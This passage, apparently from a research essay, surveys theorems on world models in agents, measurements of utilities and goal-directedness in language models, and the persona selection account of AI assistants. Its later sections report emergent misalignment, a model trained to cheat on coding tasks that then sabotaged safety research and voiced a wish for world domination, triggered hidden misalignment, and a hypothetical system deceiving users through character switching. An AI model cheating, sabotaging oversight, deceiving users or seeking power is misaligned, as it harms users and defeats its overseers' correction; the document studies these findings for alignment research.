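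For example, suppose a lift comes with an unknown probability P each time a robot calls it. Researchers tell the robot to call the lift 100 times and let it choose between two goals by its first turn. If it turns left, it succeeds only if the lift comes at most k times, and if it turns right, only if the lift comes more than k times. The robot cannot influence the count, so its best first turn depends only on which result is more likely. If P is 0.7, an ideal robot turns right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, so researchers can infer P to within about 0.01 from where it switches.

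For less than ideal agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.09 for an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent, and at most 0.20 for one that succeeds a tenth as often. The error shrinks as 1/√n, so a hundred times as many sub-goals make it about ten times smaller. An agent that usually fails must still contain an accurate model if it maintains that success rate over long enough chains. For nearly ideal agents, the error shrinks faster, roughly as 1/n.

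The model can miss rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound at n = 101 is 0.0045 even for an ideal agent. This is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

An agent whose goals are all decided by its next step does not need a predictive model. To call a lift once, a robot has to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, but not whether the chances are 51% and 50% or 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that perfect behaviour on such goals does not narrow down any individual probability.

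The paper also tests the extraction on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. Even so, as the agents learned to handle longer chains, the average error of the extracted models fell at about the rate given in the theorem.

### What it means to contain a model

In these theorems, an agent contains a model if its policy determines one, so that anyone who could query the policy with enough goals could calculate the probabilities. Similarly, if a traveller can always tell whether a town is more or less than k miles away, for any k, the answers fix the distance, even if the traveller never thinks of it as a number. An agent's policy can fix the probabilities in the same way, even if no part of the agent stores them separately or uses them to plan. To find out how a system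 represents its surroundings, researchers have to look inside it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* and found a coarse map in the activations of a language model navigating a grid.

The extracted model describes the real environment because the theorem assumes that the agent succeeds there. Richens and colleagues note that one can instead assume the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same method then recovers that model, including its mistakes. For Levine's delivery drone, the method would recover the map that marks a highway as the customer's address.

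### Chance, hidden states and bets

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 proof to agents that act partly at random. The proof requires such an agent to achieve more than half the best possible success rate. A robot that tossed a coin to choose its first turn would succeed half the time whatever P was, so its behaviour would reveal nothing about P.

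Cifuentes also covers environments that the agent cannot fully observe, and the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After the first choice, the agent can do as well as possible on these goals by acting at random, so it uses its knowledge only for that choice. It needs this knowledge because the goals refer to hidden states, and it would not need it if they referred only to its observations. The agent may never find out whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if success counted for less the longer it took. These points weaken the more dramatic readings of the theorem, since much of the knowledge it attributes to the agent is already implied by assuming near-perfect performance on such goals.

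*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), another extension, requires the agent to do well only on average, which is closer to what happened in the 20-state experiment. Nayebi treats predictions as bets. An even-odds bet on whether the lift will come shows only whether the agent thinks this more likely than not, because the agent bets the same way at 0.7 and at 0.9. If the agent can choose between betting on the lift and holding a lottery ticket that wins with probability λ, the value of λ at which it switches reveals the probability. With ten evenly spaced values of λ, the root-mean-square error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05 for a perfect bettor and at most 0.11 for one that falls 0.5% short of the best success rate on average.

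Bets also show what an agent has to remember. Suppose the lift comes 90% of the time in one corridor and 10% of the time in another. The corridors look alike, except that a sign at each entrance gives the odds. An agent that forgets the signs bets the same way in both corridors and wins half its bets on average, instead of the 90% it could win by remembering. But an agent that never bets on the lift loses nothing by forgetting. Nayebi therefore concludes that an agent's tasks determine which model it needs, and that no theorem of this kind can show that it must draw distinctions that don't matter to its goals.

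Some facts cannot be inferred from an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. For example, if two drugs each cure half of all patients, the agent's choices do not show whether the patients cured by one drug would also have recovered on the other.

### Why behaviour cannot reveal goal and model together

All these methods require the researchers to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Without that, as Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model. The formula for the expected utility of an action a shows why:

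E[u | a] = Σ_z p(z) u(a, z),

where z is the state of the world. Only the products p(z) u(a, z) affect the choice. One can replace p by any other distribution p′ that gives every state some probability, and u(a, z) by u(a, z) p(z)/p′(z), and every action keeps the same expected utility.

An agent that thinks 80% of infections are resistant and values all cures equally assigns an expected utility of 0.8 to drug B and 0.2 to drug A. A second agent thinks only half of infections are resistant, but it assigns a utility of 1.6 to curing a resistant infection and 0.4 to curing any other. It therefore calculates the same expected utilities and makes the same choice.

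Researchers could try to distinguish these agents by setting the chance of resistance themselves and telling each agent what it is. The agent that values all cures equally would switch drugs at 50%, and the other at 20%. This works only if the agent believes them. An agent that switches at a stated 20% might value all cures equally but suspect that the true figure is 50%.

Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but it assumes that an outcome has the same value in every state, which excludes the second agent. It also does not show that the agent has learned anything, because Richens and colleagues note that some beliefs and utility function may fit even purely random behaviour.

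An observer can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour if the assumptions are strong enough. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that shows this for agents that see everything, maximise utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments. The experimenter must also be free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's model of its environment and the real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

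### From the model back to the agent

Richens and colleagues place their theorem beside two older problems:

| What one knows | What one works out | Name of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Environment and policy | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goal | Environment | Extracting a world-model |

A predictor can supply only a model of the environment. Deriving the agent's policy from that model also requires knowing its goal, and deriving the goal requires knowing the policy. The theorems therefore show that an agent contains a predictor without deriving the agent from the predictor. The 2025 theorem assumes goals even more plainly, because it concerns a policy that pursues whatever goal someone gives it and does not address what the agent would do without one.

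A reduction needs to translate both beliefs and utility. The theorems translate only beliefs, and they need utility as an input. They identify an agent's beliefs with the probabilities inferred from its switches, and the error shrinks as the agent's regret falls or its chains of sub-goals lengthen.

Richens and Everitt also prove a result that goes from predictive models to capable agents, the direction a reduction requires. Given any utility function and a causal model with small errors, one can find policies whose regret grows only in proportion to those errors. But as in AIXI, the utility function and the search for a good policy are added to the predictor.

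The model also has to be causal. A perfect predictor of passive records may not have a causal model, as the stock-trading example showed. If antibiotic use and resistance are correlated in the records, antibiotics might cause resistance, or hospital stays might cause both. The same records fit either explanation, but an agent deciding whether to withhold antibiotics must distinguish the two.

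## Measurements of goals and preferences in language models

The theorems about world-models take the agent's goal as given. With a language model, researchers have to start from its choices and ask whether any utility function describes them. If none does, these systems have no goals for a theory of predictors to recover. Studies from 2026 find that utility functions fit language models' choices between two options well. The fit is worse when researchers present the options differently or look at the model's behavior in other tasks.

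### Utilities fitted to choices

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary, and the model had to answer with one token, such as A or B. A network gives every token i a score u_i, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

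P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ).

The temperature τ sets how random the sampling is. Economists use the same formula to model people who add random noise to the utility of each option and then pick the highest total. Solving for the score gives u_i = τ log P(i) plus a constant. This is the same bridge rule between utility and log probability, with τ in place of β.

This translation works for every network, so it becomes evidence of a preference only if the same utilities predict choices across different prompts. Buchanan and Foster test this with the utility function

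V = μ − bR, where R = σ² + μ².

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and b is the model's aversion to risk. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. R, which equals μ² + σ², is 0.0125 for the first and 0.0544 for the second, so a model should choose the second if b is below 0.07/0.0419, or about 1.67. We can then estimate b from the model's choices in some pairs and use it to predict the choice in every other pair.

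All twelve models were risk-averse to different degrees, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. The strength of their preferences was less stable. Moving an investment within the list could change its score, and adding a third investment that was worse than the other two could change the odds between those two. These effects matter most when a choice is close. If a change of position halves the odds in favour of an option, a 60% preference for it falls to 43%, but a 99% preference falls only to 98%.

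Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that utilities fit models' preferences about the state of the world well. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 but not the strongest models of the time. The models chose between outcomes concerning religions, animal species, countries or government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. Some of these choices were easy to predict, because many outcomes stated how many lives would be saved and saving more is usually better. But accuracy was still 92.1% for the policies, which involved no such numbers.

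The method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. Each outcome has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

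Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 23 models and 500 outcomes, and found that the fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle (preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x), compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for instance when comparing a party's victory in an election with victories by particular candidates.

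A transitive ranking can still predict individual choices poorly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests language models on seven moral principles with a standard called the weak utility model. The standard requires a single ranking under which the language model picks the higher-ranked principle at least half the time in every pair. A language model that picked the higher-ranked principle 51% of the time in every pair would pass, although the ranking would predict its choices barely better than chance.

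### How the question affects the answer

Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Their prompts made the model choose one of two outcomes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, instead compared eleven countries using a four-point rating scale with no neutral answer, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

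The forced choices reveal a consistent tendency, since random tie-breaking would not favour the same countries each time. But a utility maximiser with a real preference for Japanese lives would still express it when a neutral answer was available. The neutral answers are also ambiguous, because they could reflect either indifference or incomplete preferences, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. A model that values the lives equally should prefer saving eleven people in one country to ten in another. If it still answered "no preference", its preferences would be incomplete, and no utility function would represent them.

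Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the possible answers. This often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Buchanan and Foster found that order still affects newer ones.

We would expect some of this instability from a predictor of people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models choosing between ordinary and premium products picked the premium one, on average, more than twice as often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested buying for use. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account raised the rate by 36%. A shopper who cares only about the products and the money has little reason to treat the two payments differently, but people do. As with Allais's gambles, a network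 may depart from the theory of agents because it has learned how people choose.

### From stated preferences to behaviour

A close fit shows that a utility function predicts the tested choices, but not why. Suppose a predictor has learned how people rank outcomes, and most of the people in its data agree. Its answers will be transitive because those people's rankings are, even if nothing in the network is directed at bringing about the higher-ranked outcomes.

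Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop value systems of their own. They also find that the utilities of larger models resemble one another more closely, and suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause, as the theory of predictors would suggest. Questionnaire answers cannot settle whether models have their own values or only predict text, because both explanations predict the same answers. The explanations differ on what a model will do when it can bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

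Zhou and Ackerman gave their models such a chance by having them write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, each supposedly for a competition. If the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the texts without knowing which outcome each would fund.

| Comparison | How often the panel preferred the first |
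|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure, from 8,400 comparisons before ties were removed, is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting them reason before writing their essays made no difference.

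The other comparisons rule out the simplest explanations, because they show that the models could write better, that the panel could tell, and that the stated outcome could affect the writing. A model might still have treated the sponsor as probably fictional, in which case even a utility maximiser would have had no reason to try harder. The worse writing for harmful outcomes counts somewhat against this, though it could also be a habit from post-training. The theory of predictors plausibly explains the whole pattern, because a plea for excellence or the words "world-class" are strong evidence about what kind of text comes next, while a sponsor's choice of cause is weak evidence.

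Fitted preferences predict some of a model's other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

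*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model's answers to direct questions to predict how it would play the last round of several games, when there is no later round to plan for. The most consistent errors were in predicting how much money the model would earn for itself. Planning cannot explain errors in the last round, so either the model's preferences or the way it acted on them must have differed between the questions and the games.

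### Scoring goal-directedness

Other measures compare ways of describing a system's actions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a triangle's path around a grid containing four balloons. The "device" description predicts each move from the triangle's last move and the square in front of it. In the "agent" description, the triangle heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. Each description assigns a probability to the observed path. If the two descriptions are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes's rule the odds that the triangle is an agent are the path's probability under the agent description divided by its probability under the device description.

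When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the negative log probability of its path was 11.31 under the agent description and 18.16 under the device description, so the odds in favour of an agent were exp(6.85), or about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles, the device description fit much better. A clumsy route that took 66 steps instead of 36 still favoured the agent description, because simple reactions explained it even less well.

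The result depends on which descriptions are compared. A network trained on many routes to balloons might predict the path as well as the agent description does. The agent description's only advantage would then be that it is shorter.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a score for a particular utility function U. For a single choice among n actions, they predict the system's actions with a noisy maximiser of U,

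π_k(a | s) ∝ exp(k E[U | a, s]),

and choose the number k that makes the predictions most accurate. The score is the average log probability that π_k gives to the system's actions, minus log(1/n), which is what random guessing would achieve.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and heads towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The best k is log 2, which makes π_k choose the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is

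0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum, and one that moved at random would score zero. Multiplying U by a constant does not change the score, because k adjusts to compensate.

The same formula applies to the invented chess trap. If 70% of players find the right move, their choices score 0.08 for the goal of finding it. A perfect predictor that samples its moves has the same policy, so it also scores 0.08. If 99% of players find the move, both score 0.64. As the share of players who find the move approaches 100%, the score approaches its maximum and the sampled predictor approaches a utility maximiser. But because the score depends only on the policy, it is the same for someone who wants to win and a network that imitates them.

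The researcher also has to choose what the goal can be about. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function over its own actions, so testing a language model for goals about its own output text would be uninformative, which is the same triviality problem as with the twitching creature. The goal has to concern something the actions affect, such as the cheese. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, limit the possible goals differently, by testing whether a policy is nearly optimal for many "sparse" reward functions, which reward only a few states.

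A low score can also reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goal-directedness, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Suppose a model finds 90% of the errors when it checks single pages, but only 60% when someone asks it to correct a whole book. The gap counts against its goal-directedness because the model is able to find more errors than it did. On four tasks, most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI did not fully use their abilities.

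### Beliefs and plans inside a language model

A system may also fail because of a mistaken belief, which behaviour alone may not reveal. Arghal and colleagues therefore combined behavioural tests with measurements of the network's internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one square at a time through fully visible text mazes. The model chose a move on a shortest path 97.3% of the time in 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% in 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was following the task rather than accidental features of the layout.

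When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it collected a useless key in 67% of runs. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A utility maximiser told to reach the goal would have no reason to fetch a useless key, but a predictor trained on text about games might well fetch it.

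The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. The probes were right about 75% of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterwards. On average, they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The model's moves were optimal on the map decoded by the probes 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the decoded map, so many apparent failures may have come from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

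This evidence is limited because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move will sometimes fit a slightly wrong map by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did. Probes also recovered some of the model's plans. They identified its first move 66% of the time after it had reasoned. Before it reasoned, they got the first five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

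In preliminary attempts, the researchers changed the model's behaviour only when they altered its activations at every layer at once. They were more successful at reading information about the maze from the model than at showing that the model uses it to navigate.

### Goals that depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same behavior. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

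Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help identify its goal, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, since the classifier was given only raw weights, while the probes in the maze study used activations produced during the task and did recover useful information. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifier's limits might explain its failure.

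Their main conclusion is that a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This seems right, and the measures above make this dependence explicit, but it does not rule out a reduction. Kinetic energy also depends on the observer: a suitcase on a moving train has none relative to the passenger beside it, but plenty relative to someone on the platform. Relativity still gives approximately Newton's value for both observers. Similarly, once researchers have fixed the possible utility functions and the situations to test, how well the best of those functions predicts the system's behaviour is a fact about the system, and a theory of predictors could try to derive it.

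The comparison fails in one respect, which is that physics has exact rules for converting one observer's measurements into another's, but there are no such rules for converting one description of a goal into another. Two descriptions may fit equally well in every tested situation and still make different predictions about a new one. A reduction would have to determine which prediction is right, and this can't be done from how well the descriptions have fit so far.

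### Why the reward need not be the goal

A system trained by reinforcement learning may not want what it was rewarded for, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a mouse earns a reward for finding cheese, and all the cheese in training is yellow. A mouse that looks for yellow things earns as much as one that looks for cheese. Even if one trial in 10,000 offered white cheese and a yellow sponge, the mouse that looks for yellow things would lose only one reward in 10,000, so training would hardly discourage its goal. The two mice would still behave very differently in a house full of yellow sponges.

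MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's surroundings could separate "true" goals from "spurious" ones, which predict behaviour only in the situations already tested. One of their experiments shows that a reward and an apparent goal can differ even without such a change. They widened the rewarded area in a small grid, but the optimal policy still went to the nearest rewarded squares. A utility function that valued only those squares therefore described the policy better than the actual reward did.

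Training can give a model an intended preference over the range of choices that researchers test. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments matched the targets closely. These results don't show whether the model would be equally cautious when choosing insurance or medical treatment, and Buchanan and Foster note that people's attitudes to risk differ from one kind of decision to another.

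There is another reason for a gap, which applies even if training works perfectly. Under the KL penalty from the earlier derivation, the optimal policy π\* satisfies

β log π\*(y) = u(y) + β log π₀(y) + constant.

The left-hand side is the utility an observer would infer from the model's choices. It contains the reward u, but also a term for how likely the answer was under the base model π₀.

In the earlier example with two answers, the better one has a reward of 1 but a base probability of 0.1. With β = 1, the inferred utility of the better answer is 1.2 lower than that of the worse one. An observer would conclude that the model prefers the worse answer, although training rewarded only the better one. With β = 0.1, the inferred utility of the better answer is 0.78 higher, which is close to the true difference in reward.

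## Experiments on whether an AI assistant is a character its predictor plays

The base-model term in that formula suggests looking for an assistant's goals among the characters its network learned to predict before assistant training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains an assistant's conduct this way and is the most developed attempt so far to derive an agent's behavior from a theory of predictors. All three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

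### How training could select a character

The account has four steps.

1. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text by and about many people, fictional figures and machines. Predicting them well requires some model of their beliefs, aims and style. Marks and colleagues call each such character a persona.
2. A developer formats a user's request as a dialogue with someone called the Assistant, and the network predicts the Assistant's next turn. Even a base model can do this, and at this stage the Assistant is one character among many.
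3. Post-training makes some of the Assistant's replies more probable and others less. Each reply is evidence about who the Assistant is, so the network shifts weight towards characters who would have written it.
4. Users then talk to the resulting character, and its traits predict what it will do in situations that post-training never covered.

Post-training mainly changes the weights P(g | h) in the earlier formula for a mixture of authors, Σ_g P(g | h) π_g(a | h). In the strictest version of the account, training on examples is just Bayesian conditioning. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong.

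In a hypothetical example with three characters, the network is trained on replies in which the Assistant slips a security flaw into a program without being asked.

| Character | Starting weight | Chance of adding the flaw | Weight after one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful programmer | 90% | 0.1% | 9% | 0.03% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 5% | 43% | 8% |
| Malicious programmer | 1% | 50% | 48% | 92% |

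Suppose the malicious programmer gives harmful advice on unrelated questions 30% of the time, and the other two never do. The model's rate of harmful advice then rises from 0.3% to 14% after one example and 28% after two, although neither example contained advice. If the user had asked for the flaw and all three characters were equally likely to comply, the weights on them would not have changed.

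In practice, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) uses thousands of examples. If each one counted as a full Bayesian update, the model would settle on one character almost at once, yet fine-tuned models usually still behave well. Either the selected character misbehaves only occasionally, or each example counts for much less than a full update. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

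### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for the account is "emergent misalignment", which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned an assistant on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the assistant gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

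Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the essay, similarly reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training, it no longer expressed that desire. Marks and colleagues also describe a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

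Critics object that the account could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless or in a hurry, so a model that stayed friendly after such training would also have seemed to confirm the theory. In the invented example, if careless programmers added the flaw as often as malicious ones, the odds between them would stay at nine to one however many examples the network saw, and harmful advice would level off at about 3%. Defenders reply, plausibly, that the flaws in the training data look deliberate. Researchers could test this by measuring how strongly a base model associates each kind of flaw with malice, and use the results to forecast the effect of training before they run it.

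The bird names are harder to explain away, because few modern writers use them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. The persona account can explain this, since a reply in the Assistant's own turn is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a document written by someone else.

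Nadaf tested the account against a rival, on which training on a narrow task changes parts of the network that also govern other behaviour. If the rival is right, spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects should dilute the effect. If the network instead infers a character, the spread should strengthen the effect, because bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one. The spread-out data caused more misalignment, even after Nadaf allowed for the effects of combining four separately trained changes.

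Another of Nadaf's results, however, was the reverse of what the account predicts. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the same code with an educational framing did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The discrepancy may come from the size of the one model Nadaf used, which has 14 billion parameters, but it shows that framing does not always protect against misalignment. *Conditional misalignment*, a 2026 paper, reports that common countermeasures can leave emergent misalignment hidden until a trigger appears in the context.

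### Traces of characters inside the network

If post-training selects characters, the network should represent them before post-training begins. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found an internal feature that controls emergent misalignment. The model misbehaves more when researchers amplify the feature and less when they suppress it. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Other researchers found an "Assistant axis", a direction in a network's activations that tracks how strongly the network is playing the Assistant. The axis also exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

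Studies from later in 2026 support the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that a model's activation directions for character traits had formed early in pretraining and could still steer the model after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could read emotions from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of post-trained models.

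Nadaf went further by removing such a structure. Nadaf ran the model on the same replies under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in the model's activations defined a small set of directions for character. When Nadaf blocked these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model without the bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

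This is good evidence that the directions can cause misalignment. The evidence that training depends on them is weaker, because blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which left it nothing to generalise. Nadaf also extracted the directions from a post-trained model, which leaves open whether they came from pretraining.

Two findings bear more directly on beliefs and utilities. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had a model read text written in the voice of another character while its prompt told it to expect the Assistant. The text surprised the model at first, but less so as evidence for the other character accumulated, as it would with a Bayesian predictor that had a strong prior for the Assistant. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave one model seven personas with different tastes in tasks. A probe trained to read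 one persona's preferences from the activations also predicted those of the other six, more accurately than the overlap in their tastes would explain. So the characters seem to share machinery for evaluating options, which is consistent with a single predictor supplying all their utility functions.

Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be lopsided, because researchers may find features inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than those created by post-training. Some features appear only after post-training. They made up less than 1% of the total in one study, and they often concern refusals or questions about the model's own emotions.

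### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues ask whether the system could still surprise someone who knew everything about the Assistant's beliefs, aims and habits, and they describe a range of answers.

| View | Where the goals are | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | In the network, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | A goal that persists whichever character is speaking and that none of the characters has |
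| Router | Partly in a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks | Changes of character that serve the training reward, while each character behaves normally |
| Operating system | Only in the characters | Goals that change or disappear when the character does |

The first name comes from a popular cartoon of language models as a tentacled monster wearing a friendly mask. On the third view, the network resembles the laws of physics in *Simulators*, which are not directed toward any particular outcome.

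Marks and colleagues illustrate the router, the least familiar of the three, with two characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob knows nothing after 2020. Developers train the network to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob's denial is true, so the system deceives its users although no character is dishonest, and studying Alice's personality would never reveal the deception.

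In intermediate cases, the hidden agent may itself be a character, such as an actor who plays the Assistant and has private motives. Or the network may be predicting a whole story in which a helpful machine turns harmful near the end without having planned to.

Some behaviour counts against a strong shoggoth view, in which an agent with its own goals has taken over the network and merely plays the assistant. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the dialogue format, it continued them as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. Such an agent would presumably have goals outside the dialogue format too.

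A coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues complicates this. A user's message says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the user requests, and the model continues the text from just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. The 50 versions paired each of five tasks the Assistant likes with each of five it dislikes, in both orders. The post-trained model systematically favoured the result the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

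A good predictor would not do this. If the coin is fair, a forecast of 50% has an expected log loss of 0.69, while Claude's forecast, rescaled so that the probabilities of heads and tails add up to one, has an expected loss of about 2.25. The post-trained network is therefore no longer a pure predictor, at least in this setting.

This bias does not show that the network is trying to influence the coin, because the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the rest of the text. Standard post-training scores only the Assistant's words, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out, so nothing corrects bad predictions of the user's words. That study repeated the test on models fine-tuned to give bad replies to ordinary requests. Their bias shrank, and in some cases reversed in favour of the harmful task, even though their training contained no evidence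 that users had changed. In all six settings tested with instruction-trained models, the Assistant's own preferences also predicted which pairs of tasks would produce the largest bias.

The bias therefore changes with the Assistant's preferences. This fits leakage well and is some evidence against an outer agent with separate aims, which would have no reason to prefer a different outcome when the Assistant did. But fine-tuning may have changed the outer agent as well. A sharper test would have the model play a character who dislikes what the Assistant likes, and check whether the user's coin flips are biased toward that character's preferences or the Assistant's.

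The Assistant's preferences also affect choices that it presents as random. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models to pick activities at random. When the models could consult a clock as a source of randomness, their choices had a correlation of 0.53 with their preferences, partly because they often decided how to interpret the time after seeing it. With a tool that returned a fair coin flip, the correlation fell to 0.14.

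### An agent that uses a simulator

A rival account gives reinforcement learning a larger role. Pretraining scores each prediction immediately, but reinforcement learning on long tasks may give a reward only after hundreds of steps. A system has to plan ahead to earn that reward, and the account holds that enough of this training produces an agent that uses the pretrained simulator as a source of information.

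Its proponents imagine an optimiser that knows nothing about chess but can consult a simulated grandmaster. At first it plays whatever the grandmaster recommends. Later it asks for reasons and notices where playing like a grandmaster differs from playing to win. Eventually it ignores the advice and uses only the grandmaster's knowledge of how the pieces move. By then the theory of predictors still describes where the agent's knowledge came from, but no longer its goal.

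Reinforcement learning can create agents without characters, since programs have learned to play superhuman chess from random weights. Marks and colleagues expect language models to be different, because a pretrained network already contains working models of agents, and adapting one is easier than building another from scratch. The persona account did not seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they think it could as post-training grows further.

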